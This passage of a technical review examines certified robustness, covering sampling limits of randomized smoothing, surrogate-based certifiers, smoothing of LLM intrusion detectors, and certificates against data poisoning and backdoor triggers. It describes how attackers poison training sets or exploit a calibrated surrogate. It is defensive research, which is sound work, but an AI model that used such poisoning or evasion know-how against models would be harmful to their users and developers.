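The certifier doesn't know $p$ exactly, and even a unanimous vote cannot prove that $p$ equals 1. If all $n$ votes go to $A$, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value that satisfies $\underline{p}^{\,n} = \alpha$, or $\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n}$. This puts a ceiling on the certified radius, however robust the model is. For $\alpha = 0.001$ the ceilings are:

| Votes, all for one class | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest certified radius |
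|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | $1.83\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | $4.35\sigma$ |

Increasing the number of votes from 100,000 to a million takes ten times the computation and raises the largest certifiable radius by about 14%. When the votes are less one-sided, sampling error soon has little effect on the radius. If $A$ wins 90% of 200 votes, the lower bound is about 0.82 and the radius about $0.9\sigma$, compared with $1.28\sigma$ for a known $p$ of 0.9. With 100,000 votes and the same share, the radius is $1.26\sigma$.

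Those votes take a lot of computing time. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, would take over 1,500 GPU-hours at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported. A certifier can save some time by using a short pilot run to decide how many votes each image needs. When Park and colleagues tested such a rule on CIFAR-10, it used 5,883 votes on average instead of 10,000, and certified 70.87% of images at radius zero instead of 70.88%. The guarantee still holds if the final bound uses only votes drawn after the pilot.

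The usual formula also discards information that the votes contain. It assumes that every vote not cast for $A$ goes to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues have a fuller formula that uses the runner-up's probability $p_B$ as well:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

If $A$ has 60% of the votes and the runner-up only 10%, the simple formula gives a radius of $0.25\sigma$ and the full formula gives $0.77\sigma$. The full formula can also certify a class that has less than half the votes.

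Some randomized smoothing certificates need confidence bounds for several classes that all hold simultaneously. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the allowed failure probability by the number of bounds. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this lowers the allowed failure probability for each class from one in a thousand to one in a million, which widens every interval. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of bounds. Its method uses a pilot run of 100 votes to identify the top class and the runner-up, then merges the remaining classes into one group. If that group has more votes than the runner-up, the method takes classes out of it until the groups are balanced. Fresh votes then supply one bound per group, and an upper bound on a whole group also holds for each class in it.

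On 500 ImageNet images with 10,000 votes each, three to five groups were usually enough. For a unanimous vote, reducing the number of bounds from 1,000 to four raises the maximum certified radius from about $2.99\sigma$ to $3.15\sigma$, a modest gain that does not weaken the guarantee. Delattre and colleagues also found that some earlier papers had split the failure probability incorrectly. They give a counterexample in which dividing it by two, regardless of the number of classes, does not achieve the stated confidence.

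### From a round ball to a square box

The box of inputs that an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ allows has corners at $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the original, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. An $\ell_2$ certificate therefore covers the whole box only if

$$R \ge \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

The ball that encloses the box also contains many changes that the attacker isn't allowed to make, and the certificate has to cover those too.

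On CIFAR-10, covering the common limit of $8/255$ per pixel value takes an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74, which $\sigma = 0.5$ can certify only if the vote is nearly unanimous. ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels have 150,528 values, so the same limit requires a radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would obscure the picture.

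Gaussian noise suits the $\ell_2$ distance, and three papers from 2020 largely ruled out finding another kind of noise that suits the $\ell_\infty$ distance better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues) proves that, for a broad class of distributions that draw each pixel's noise independently, the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$, a rate Gaussian noise already achieves. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues) proves a limit of the same order for any certificate that uses only vote shares. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues) shows that an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee of $\epsilon$ for every base classifier requires the noise on nearly every pixel to grow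 in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

These theorems apply to methods that use only the votes and whose guarantees must hold for every possible network. A particular network may withstand much larger $\ell_\infty$ changes, but proving this would require more information about it.

### Ruling out sharp boundaries

One such piece of information is how quickly the network's output can change. In the worst-case half-space, the output for $A$ jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary, which is impossible for a network with a small Lipschitz constant. Delattre and colleagues consider a base classifier that gives each class a score between 0 and 1 instead of casting a single vote, and whose score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The score then needs a distance of at least $1/L$ to fall from 1 to 0, so even in the worst case it falls gradually, and the average score drops more slowly than it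 would with the half-space as the attacker moves the input.

They illustrate this with $L = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.12$, values based on a CIFAR-10 network. The ramp is then 0.25 wide, about twice the standard deviation of the noise. If the average score for $A$ is 0.9, the ordinary radius is 0.154, but a ramp of this width would bring the score down to one half over a distance of about 0.18, which is 17% more. The advantage fades as $\sigma$ grows, because the ramp becomes narrower relative to the noise and so closer to a cliff.

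The theorem is sound if $L$ is a proven upper limit, but such limits are hard to get. The quick method is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. For ResNet-110, a standard image network, trained with noise of 0.5, the product is about 9.7 billion, while a search for the steepest change near actual inputs found 19. A limit in the billions allows the output to change almost as abruptly as having no limit would, so the gain in certified radius disappears. The search may miss the steepest place, so its result can be too small and the resulting radius too large.

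Delattre and colleagues used such estimates in an experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The adjusted curve moved closer to the accuracy under attack, but they present it as an approximation that helps explain the gap, not as a guarantee. They add that their attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly, so the measured robustness is probably somewhat too high. Part of the gap may therefore come from the weakness of the attack.

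A sound version seems feasible for networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants. For LiResNet, the tested network of this type, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was 6 and the local estimate was 4.8. By the same arithmetic as above, $L = 6$ would still raise the radius by about 8%. However, this approach loses one of smoothing's main advantages, because the certifier now needs the weights and a particular kind of network.

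### Predicting the votes instead of counting them

Two methods from 2026 are designed to avoid most of the sampling. Laplace-bridged smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, runs the network once and computes how its internal features respond to small changes in the input. It treats this response as linear, which makes the class scores under noise approximately Gaussian, and adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer. It then replaces the distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of shares that add up to one. Drawing 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution takes little time. The method counts how often $A$ has the largest share, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count and uses that bound in the usual formula.

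On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, Lin and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Certified at radius 0 (%) | At radius 0.5 (%) | At radius 1.0 (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes, no noise in training | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Counting votes, noise in training | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Laplace-bridged, no noise in training | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |

On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, the method cut the time per image for another network from 691 seconds to 1.4, but its certificates aren't fully proven. The confidence bound is valid for samples from the Dirichlet distribution, whereas Cohen's theorem requires a bound on the votes of the actual network. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the scores vary little, but their proof contains an unknown constant, and the certified radius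 includes no allowance for the error. The proof also doesn't cover the earlier step of treating the network as linear, which they justify for small noise. The noise is large at $\sigma = 0.5$, where its length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 28, half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

The table suggests that the error is large. Counting 100,000 votes determines a class's share to within about half a percentage point. On a network trained without noise, counting gave the right class a majority on 8.4% of images, while the Laplace-bridged method gave it one on 85.4%. If both rows use the same network, most of the Laplace-bridged certificates are wrong about the smoothed classifier, so the formal guarantee does not hold.

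RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, instead trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. It learns from 10,000 votes on each training image. Its predictions can be too high, so a calibration step lowers them. On held-out images, the certifier counts real votes and records how far each predicted share exceeds the lower bound from the count. It then picks an offset that covers this excess for most of these images and subtracts it from every later prediction.

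RRISE's certified accuracy at radius zero was 70.26% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.88% for counting 10,000 votes. Across four image datasets, the loss was at most 0.84 points. The time saved makes up for the training time after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or around 200,000 on CIFAR-10 compared with adaptive sampling. RRISE saves time, but its radii are no closer to the true ones.

Calibration still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. The corrected share is a valid lower bound for a given percentage of inputs, on average over inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration images. The main comparison allowed a 25% failure rate for both RRISE and counted votes. With counted votes, each input has its own small chance of an unlucky sample, which a fresh count would probably correct. The surrogate returns the same radius for the same image every time, so running it again doesn't correct an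 overestimated share.

An attacker can exploit this by looking for images that the surrogate overrates, or by attacking the surrogate itself. The second attack is possible because the system returns the surrogate's answer, while the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier's answer. An altered image does not come from the same source as the calibration images, so the guarantee that the surrogate and the smoothed classifier agree no longer applies to it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on deployment inputs resembling the calibration set.

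### A gap of 30 points

The sampling limit is easy to see when the smoothed model is large. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses language models that read a description of a network connection and classify it as normal or as a type of attack. The noise affects only the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet counts and port numbers. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has 14 of these features and HIKARI-2021 has 25. Each vote requires running an eight-billion-parameter model, so Li used only 200 votes per input.

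With Qwen3-8B on HIKARI-2021, the median certified radius was 0.456 at $\sigma = 0.25$, 0.913 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1.826 at $\sigma = 1$. Each is $1.826\sigma$, the largest radius that 200 votes can certify. The vote was therefore unanimous for at least half of the certified inputs, and their true radii could be anywhere above that limit.

Li also tested the smoothed models with attacks built against a different classifier. The models withstood between 91.4% and 100% of these attacks, while certified accuracy at the same nominal size was 16 to 32 points lower. On HIKARI-2021, at size 0.15, the models withstood 100% of the attacks, but certified accuracy was 70%. Li attributes the gap to the conservative bound from 200 votes, but another of Li's experiments suggests that sampling explains little of it. Raising the number of votes to 1,000 increased certified accuracy at radius 0.05 by an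 average of 1.2 points across six combinations of model and dataset, and by at most 4.1 points.

Much of the gap arises because the two figures are defined differently, as Li partly acknowledges. The attack figure counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, while certified accuracy counts all inputs. The model in this comparison, a smoothed version of LLaMA3-8B, classifies 88% of HIKARI-2021 inputs correctly. Counting all inputs therefore lowers the attack figure from 100% to roughly 88% and the gap from 30 points to about 18. At size 0.05, the same correction reduces the gap from 17 points to about 5, and the extra votes would close most of what remains.

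The attack and the certificate also use different norms. The attacker may change each feature by up to the stated size, while the certificate limits the total $\ell_2$ change. With 25 features, a limit of 0.05 on each corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25. Certified accuracy falls from 81.7% at radius 0.05 to 65.0% at radius 0.25, so the corrected gap widens again to about 22 points. At size 0.15 the required radius is 0.75, well above the ceiling of 0.456 for 200 votes at this noise level, so no input can be certified against the whole attack.

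The share of the remaining 22 points that is slack also depends on the attack. An attack built for another classifier misses weaknesses specific to the smoothed model, so a direct attack on that model would probably succeed more often.

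## Why do voting ensembles understate how much poisoning they withstand?

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of one input. Voting can also protect against poisoning if the voters are models trained on separate pieces of the training data. Poisoning a few examples then affects only a few models, and a clear majority survives. Certifying a prediction only requires counting votes, so the method works for any model, including deep networks. But the count doesn't show how much poison it takes to change a single model's vote, so the certifier has to assume that one poisoned example is enough. This assumption accounts for most of the gap between the amount of poisoning the ensemble is certified to withstand and the amount it can actually withstand.

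### Deep Partition Aggregation

The standard method is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), by Levine and Feizi. It has three steps:

1. Apply a fixed hash function to each training example to get a number, and use the remainder after dividing by $k$ to assign the example to one of $k$ parts. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Classify a test input by majority vote. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

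The hash value must depend only on the example. If the parts were filled in order of arrival, an attacker could change all $k$ models by inserting one image at the front, which would shift every later image into a different part. With a hash, each insertion or deletion changes exactly one part and so at most one vote.

Suppose class $A$ wins with $n_A$ votes. Switching one vote from $A$ to a rival $B$ shrinks $A$'s lead by two, so the certificate is half the lead, rounded down:

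$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - \max_{B \ne A}\,(n_B + t_B)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Here $t_B$ is 1 if $B$ would win a tie against $A$, and 0 otherwise. After $\rho$ insertions or deletions, at most $\rho$ models have changed their votes, so $A$ has lost at most $\rho$ votes and each rival has gained at most $\rho$. $A$'s lead over any rival has therefore shrunk by at most $2\rho$, which is not enough to change the winner.

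For example, suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 between two classes, with ties going to the leader. The lead is 4 and the certificate is 2. Two switched votes produce a 5–5 tie, which the leader wins, and a third makes it 4–6, so the leader loses.

The lead can never exceed $k$, so the certificate can never exceed $k/2$, however robust the models are.

An altered example counts as two changes because the new version may have a different hash value and land in another part, changing two models. This rule is stricter than necessary for label flips, because the hash is based on the pixel sum, which does not depend on the label. A relabelled image therefore stays in its part and affects only one model.

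Levine and Feizi have a separate version for attackers who can change only labels. Since the images are trustworthy, the defender can sort them and deal them out evenly, and can use all of them, without labels, to learn a set of features. Each model is then a small classifier that uses these shared features and the labels in its own part. A flip counts once. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the results were:

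| Parts | Average accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certified flips | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.06 | 90.89 | 25 | 25 |
| 250 | 86.25 | 90.33 | 124 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 75.83 | 89.02 | 392 | 500 |

With 50 parts, at least half of the test images reach the ceiling. The median then reflects the number of votes, as the certified radius does after a unanimous vote in randomized smoothing, and the true robustness could be anywhere above it.

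The defender can raise the ceiling only by training more models on less data each. Shared features reduce the loss of accuracy, but the defender can't use them when the attacker can also alter images. In that case, splitting the CIFAR-10 training data into 250 parts instead of 50 lowered the average accuracy of a single model from 56.39% to 35.17%, and the median certificate from 9 insertions or deletions to 5.

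### One example, one lost model

When the CIFAR-10 training set is split into 50 parts, each model learns from about 1,000 images. One poisoned image may well leave a model's answer on a given test input unchanged, but some training procedures would let that image dictate the answer, and they can't be ruled out from the votes alone. The certificate is therefore the strongest guarantee possible from the votes alone, but it can still be far below the amount of poisoning the ensemble actually withstands.

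The pessimistic assumption is true in one extreme case. To tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, Levine and Feizi sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters, then gave each of 13,007 models the label of one training image. Each model gives a test image that same label if the two images fall in the same cluster, and the opposite label if they don't. Flipping the training label always reverses the model's vote, so the certificate has no slack. The vote was right on 95.5% of test images, and every correct prediction survives 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. This works because the two digits separate almost perfectly into clusters without any labels, which is rare in harder tasks.

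### Which models can one example reach?

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) keeps the assumption that the attacker controls the vote of any poisoned model, and tightens the count in another way. The method splits the data into $kd$ small parts and sends each part to $d$ of $kd$ models. Each model trains on $d$ parts, which together hold about as many examples as one part in DPA. A poisoned example reaches $d$ models instead of one, but there are $d$ times as many models, so it reaches the same fraction of them as in DPA.

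The improvement comes from the grouping. Under DPA, the attacker can aim every poisoned example at a model that votes for the leader. Under Finite Aggregation, each example reaches a fixed group of $d$ models, and some of these may already vote for the rival. The most that poisoning part $j$ can take off $A$'s lead over $B$ is

$$D_j = \sum_{i \in \text{group } j} \left(1 + [i \text{ votes } A] - [i \text{ votes } B]\right),$$

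where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A model that votes for $A$ adds 2, one that votes for a third class adds 1, and one that already votes for $B$ adds nothing. The prediction is safe against $r$ insertions or deletions if, for every rival, the $r$ largest values of $D_j$ add up to no more than the lead after the tie allowance. If $d = 2$ and a part feeds one model that votes for $A$ and one that votes for $B$, poisoning it costs $A$ a lead of 2, whereas the coarser count would deduct 4.

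Wang and colleagues applied both counts to the same trained models to measure how much slack the finer count removes. On CIFAR-10, with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, it raised the certified radius of 37.92% of test images, by an average of 1.18 examples. Certified accuracy at 10 insertions or deletions was 50.31%, compared with 46.44% for ordinary DPA at the same $k$. At 20, it rose only from 19.36% to 19.93%. The largest gains on the three datasets they tested were between 3 and 5 percentage points, and accuracy on clean data stayed about the same. The main drawback is that training takes $d$ times as long.

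### A second round of voting

A majority vote also discards information when there are many classes. If $A$ leads $B$, the models that vote for $C$ add nothing to $A$'s lead, even if they all score $A$ far above $B$. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round to use this information. The first round picks the two classes with the most votes, and in the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

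Suppose ten models cast 5 votes for $A$, 3 for $B$ and 2 for $C$, and $A$ wins ties. $A$ leads by 2, so the ordinary certificate covers one switched vote. If both models that voted for $C$ score $A$ above $B$, $A$ wins the run-off against $B$ by 7 to 3, and the attacker must switch three votes to reverse the result.

However, the attacker can now also win by lifting both $B$ and $C$ above $A$ in the first round, which eliminates $A$, or by taking votes from $B$ so that $C$ reaches the run-off and beats $A$ there. Rezaei and colleagues compute a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples for each route and take the smallest. In the example, eliminating $A$ in the first round also takes three switched votes (two from $A$ to $C$ and one from $A$ to $B$). If $B$'s voters all prefer $A$ to $C$, making $C$ win the run-off takes four. The minimum is three, so the certificate rises from 1 to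 2.

The run-off needs no extra training. It raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The gains over Finite Aggregation were similar. The gains are largest against large attacks. The run-off can do slightly worse against small ones, because models that misclassified the input in the first round also vote in the second. A run-off also changes which class wins, unlike the finer count in Finite Aggregation, so part of its gain may be real robustness that the plain vote lacked.

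Rezaei and colleagues also report improvements of up to 27 points, but little of this comes from the run-off. The 27-point figure compares Finite Aggregation with a boosted ensemble that uses a run-off and in which each voter averages 32 networks trained on the same part with different random seeds. At 20 insertions or deletions on CIFAR-10, the boosted ensemble with a run-off certified 47.61% of test images, compared with 19.93% for Finite Aggregation. Adding the run-off to the boosted ensemble gained at most 3.70 points on that dataset, so at least 24 of the 27.7 points come from better base models. The 47.61% result is also out of line with neighbouring results, since going from 16 to 32 networks per part added 20 points there but less than half a point at the same attack size on GTSRB.

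### Random samples and hashed samples

Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) is an older kind of ensemble that trains each model on a random sample of the data, so one example can appear in several samples. Levine and Feizi point out that the usual advice for related methods, to give each model about half the data, would defeat a poisoning defence because a single poisoned example would reach about half of the models.

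With small samples, random selection spreads poison about as widely as partitioning does. In a dataset the size of MNIST with 50 labelled examples per model, 200 flipped labels reach 15.4% of randomly chosen samples on average, and at most 16.7% of disjoint parts. The disadvantage of random selection is sampling error, because its certificate applies to a vote over all possible samples, which the certifier has to estimate from the models actually trained. Randomized smoothing of test inputs has the same problem, but reducing the error there only requires running the same network more times, rather than training more models.

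Wang and colleagues compare published results on CIFAR-10. With 10 poisoned examples, DPA certified more than 46% of test images using 50 parts, while random selection certified less than 40%. With 20 poisoned examples, DPA certified about 34% using 250 parts, while random selection certified less than 25%. The random selection results have a 0.1% chance of error and use somewhat more general threat models.

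*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids the sampling error by treating the samples and the trained models as fixed. If the certifier knows only the samples and the votes, no guarantee can hold against an attacker who can influence more than half of the models. The limit on guaranteed tolerance is therefore the size of the smallest group of training examples with at least one member in more than half of the samples. Random sampling can make this number low by placing some examples in many samples by chance.

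Hash bagging removes this element of chance. One hash function splits the training set into as many parts as the chosen sample size allows, and each part trains one model. If the designer wants more models, a second hash function splits the whole set again differently. With six examples, samples of three and three models, the first hash supplies two models and the second supplies the third, so no example can reach more than two. In an ensemble of 100 models where no example reaches more than 5, an attacker must poison at least 11 examples to affect a majority of them. If one hash function supplies all the models, hash bagging is the same as DPA.

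### One attack on the whole test set

Certified accuracy also understates robustness because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the full budget separately on each test input. Wang and colleagues give an example with two test inputs and a budget that can change either prediction but not both. Certified accuracy is 0%, although any single attack leaves at least one prediction correct.

Chen and colleagues remove this slack with a collective certificate. They write the attack as an integer program in which a yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker alters it, and the number of altered examples must stay within the budget. They assume the attacker fully controls every model whose sample contains an altered example. The program then finds the largest number of test predictions that one such attack can change. At least the remaining number of predictions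 are guaranteed to stay the same, although nobody can say in advance which ones.

Solving this program exactly is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test set into groups, solve the problem for each group with the full budget, and add up the damage. The resulting bound is still sound, and the computation grows linearly with the size of the test set. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take longer, while groups of one reproduce the ordinary certificates. Chen and colleagues report that the collective certificate can be much stronger than the ordinary count.

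Wang and colleagues measured the understatement for the smallest possible attack, a single insertion or deletion. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, DPA classified 70.15% of clean test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 67.85%. The guaranteed accuracy rose to 68.79% when the attacker had to use the same change for the whole test set, so about two fifths of the apparent loss came from letting the attacker choose a different change for each image. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, the certified and guaranteed accuracies were the same. Wang and colleagues did not measure the understatement for larger attacks because their method of computing it is inefficient.

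Assuming a fresh poisoning budget for each prediction understates robustness only if the attacker wants to change many predictions. An attacker with a single target can use the whole budget on it, so a collective certificate does not improve the guarantee for that prediction.

### The price of a vote

All the methods so far treat a model as compromised as soon as one poisoned example reaches it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for label flips. Its method, EnsembleCert, first computes how many labels the attacker must flip in a model's own part of the training data to change its vote to each of the other classes. It then finds the fewest flips, across all the models, that would overturn the majority.

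In the 7–3 example, the attacker has to switch three votes. If each leading vote takes 4 flips to switch, the attacker needs 12, so the prediction survives 11 flips, compared with the 2 certified by the vote count alone. If the seven leading votes take 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9 flips, the three easiest to switch take 7 in total and the certificate is 6. If every vote takes a single flip, the certificate is 2 again, so EnsembleCert can never do worse than the vote count.

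With more than two classes, the cheapest attack is harder to find. For each model that votes for the leader $A$, the attacker has three options:

- leave it alone, at no cost;
- switch it to the rival $B$, which cuts $A$'s lead over $B$ by 2;
- switch it to whichever class is cheapest to reach, which cuts the lead by 1 if that class isn't $B$.

The attacker can also move a vote from a third class to $B$, which cuts the lead over $B$ by 1. Choosing one option per model to reach a required total cut with the least poisoning is the multiple-choice knapsack problem. Dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to the square of the number of models.

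Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the certifier only has to check when $B$ overtakes $A$, not whether $B$ also beats every other class. If a third class ends up in front, the prediction has changed anyway, and targeting that class requires no more flips. The certifier solves one knapsack problem for each possible rival, takes the smallest number of flips and subtracts one.

The main experiments use ScaLabelCert, a companion method for extremely wide neural networks, to calculate how much poisoning it takes to change each model's vote. With several classes, it gives lower and upper bounds on this amount instead of exact values. The lower bounds keep the certificate sound. Using the upper bounds instead gave nearly the same medians, so relying on lower bounds loosens the certificate very little for these models.

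With strongly regularised models, EnsembleCert produced the following medians. The last column shows the most that a vote count could certify for any ensemble of that size.

| Dataset | Parts | Median certified flips | Ceiling for a vote count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 | 500 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 6 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 | 600 |

In the first row, both methods use the same models and votes, so the whole difference between 5 and 219 is slack in the vote count. The two certificates converge as the number of parts grows. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has only 50 labels, and one flip can often change its vote, as the vote count assumes.

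These results depend heavily on regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model from following individual labels too closely. At a low setting of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a few flips could sway even a model trained on a large part. Knowing how many flips it took to sway each model then added little, and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. The trend reversed between settings of 1 and 5, and the CIFAR-10 medians in the table come from a setting of 100. The turning point differs between datasets, and the MNIST medians come from a setting of 0.1. The advantage of few parts therefore applies only to models that already resist label flips.

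### A gain over what?

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that EnsembleCert certifies up to 26.5% more flips on CIFAR-10 than the existing black-box approach (219 against 173), with a hundredth of the parts. Both figures come from their own type of base model at the same regularisation setting, which may not be the best for the black-box approach's 1,000 small parts.

Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised ensemble had already reached a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, using the same pretrained features as the newer 1,000-part ensemble but a different classifier on top. Certifying 392 flips by counting votes requires the winner to lead by at least 784 votes out of 1,000. The newer ensemble's median is 173, so its typical lead is at most about 350 votes. Its models agree much less often, which makes it a weak baseline.

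The two medians are also calculated differently. Levine and Feizi count all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only the correctly classified ones, which can only raise the median. Calculating both the same way would leave the gap between 219 and 392 unchanged or widen it. The older ensemble also does better on MNIST, where it certified a median of 485 flips with 1,200 parts and 645 with 3,000, compared with 356 for EnsembleCert with 12. Its certificates also come from vote counts, so its true robustness may be higher still.

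EnsembleCert needs far fewer models to certify a median of hundreds of flips, and its certificates are not capped at half the number of parts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model trained on all the data often had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, one such model still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, whereas a vote among 1,000 models cannot certify any beyond 500.

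However, the guarantee covers only label flips, not attacks that insert or alter images. The certificate also assumes that the features, which come from a network trained in advance on the unlabelled images, are fixed and clean. The values ScaLabelCert computes are strictly valid only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has $w$ neurons, the output can differ from the theory by an amount that shrinks roughly as $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$. Computing the certificate takes about 5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 parts and nearly two minutes with 500.

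For finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a looser method to estimate how many poisoned labels it takes to change each model's vote. The method bounds how far poisoned labels can move a model's weights during training. Because the computation is demanding, they tested it on CIFAR-10 with linear models and split the training data into only a few parts. EnsembleCert still certified substantially more images than the vote count did, even though the method underestimates the number of labels needed.

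## Can the training process itself be bounded?

EnsembleCert tightens a certificate based on vote counts by using the amount of poison needed to change each model's vote. Computing that amount requires tracking how the poison affects training, and a certifier that can do this for one model may not need an ensemble. The weights, which are fixed in an evasion certificate, are then unknowns that change at every training step.

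### An interval for every parameter

Gradient descent trains a network in small steps. Each step takes a batch of training examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises as each weight changes. It then averages these gradients and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which runs this ordinary procedure and also keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight:

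1. Set both limits to the weight's starting value, which the attacker cannot change.
2. For each example in the batch, bound its gradient over all weights within the current limits. This range accounts for poison in earlier batches.
3. Compute a second, wider range for the same example in case the attacker has altered its features or its label. If the attacker may replace it with anything at all, training has to clip every gradient to a fixed range, or a single example could move a weight arbitrarily far.
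4. Add up the upper ends of the first ranges. Then use the altered values for the $n$ examples where this raises the sum most, where $n$ is the attacker's budget, and divide by the batch size. This gives an upper limit $\Delta_U$ on the average gradient, and the same calculation with the lower ends gives $\Delta_L$.
5. With learning rate $\alpha$, update the limits on the weight $\theta$:

$$[\theta_L,\ \theta_U] \leftarrow [\theta_L - \alpha\Delta_U,\ \theta_U - \alpha\Delta_L].$$

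The gradient ranges are computed by bound propagation, with intervals for the weights as well as the inputs. If only intervals are used, a training step takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary one.

After the last training step, the limits contain the final weights for every allowed training set. To certify a prediction, the certifier runs the test input through the network with intervals in place of weights and checks that the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. One bounded training run is enough for all test inputs. Replacing the test input with a range of inputs extends the certificate to backdoor triggers.

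### One weight over twenty steps

A model with a single weight $w$, which it outputs for every input, shows how the limits spread. It trains on the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$, so the gradient for an example with label $y$ is $w-y$. Each batch has ten examples: eight with label 0, one with label 1 and one with label −1. The learning rate is 0.1, and training clips gradients to between −1 and 1. If $w$ starts at 0, clean training leaves it there because the gradients cancel.

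Now suppose the attacker can replace one example in every batch. Turning a gradient of 1 into −1 changes the sum by 2, the average by 0.2 and the weight by 0.02. After one step, the weight lies between −0.02 and 0.02, and this interval is exact.

The second step adds feedback, because the gradients of the clean examples depend on the weight. If the weight lies between $-d$ and $d$, so do the gradients of the eight examples with label 0. To get the new upper limit, AGT starts from a weight of $d$ and subtracts the lowest possible average gradient, in which these eight gradients equal $-d$. The limit therefore grows to

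$$d + 0.1\,(0.8d + 0.2) = 1.08d + 0.02.$$

But when the weight is $d$, the eight gradients are $+d$ and pull it back towards zero. They could be $-d$ only if the weight were $-d$ at the same moment. The attacker can actually push the weight no further than $0.91d + 0.02$.

| Steps | AGT's upper limit | Furthest the attacker can push the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.084 |
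| 10 | 0.290 | 0.136 |
| 20 | 0.915 | 0.189 |

The attacker can never push the weight past 0.222, however long training lasts, because the clean examples correct most of the damage. In AGT's intervals, that correction makes the bound grow further. A larger batch helps at first, since one poisoned example among 1,000 moves the weight by only 0.0002 a step, but the bound still grows by almost 10% at each step. This fits Sosnin and colleagues' advice that useful guarantees often require larger batches, fewer passes through the data, or both.

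Networks with many weights add two further errors. AGT picks the $n$ most damaging examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to poison the same $n$ for all of them. It also bounds each example's gradient separately, so the worst cases for two examples may assume different values for the same weights.

### A budget for each batch

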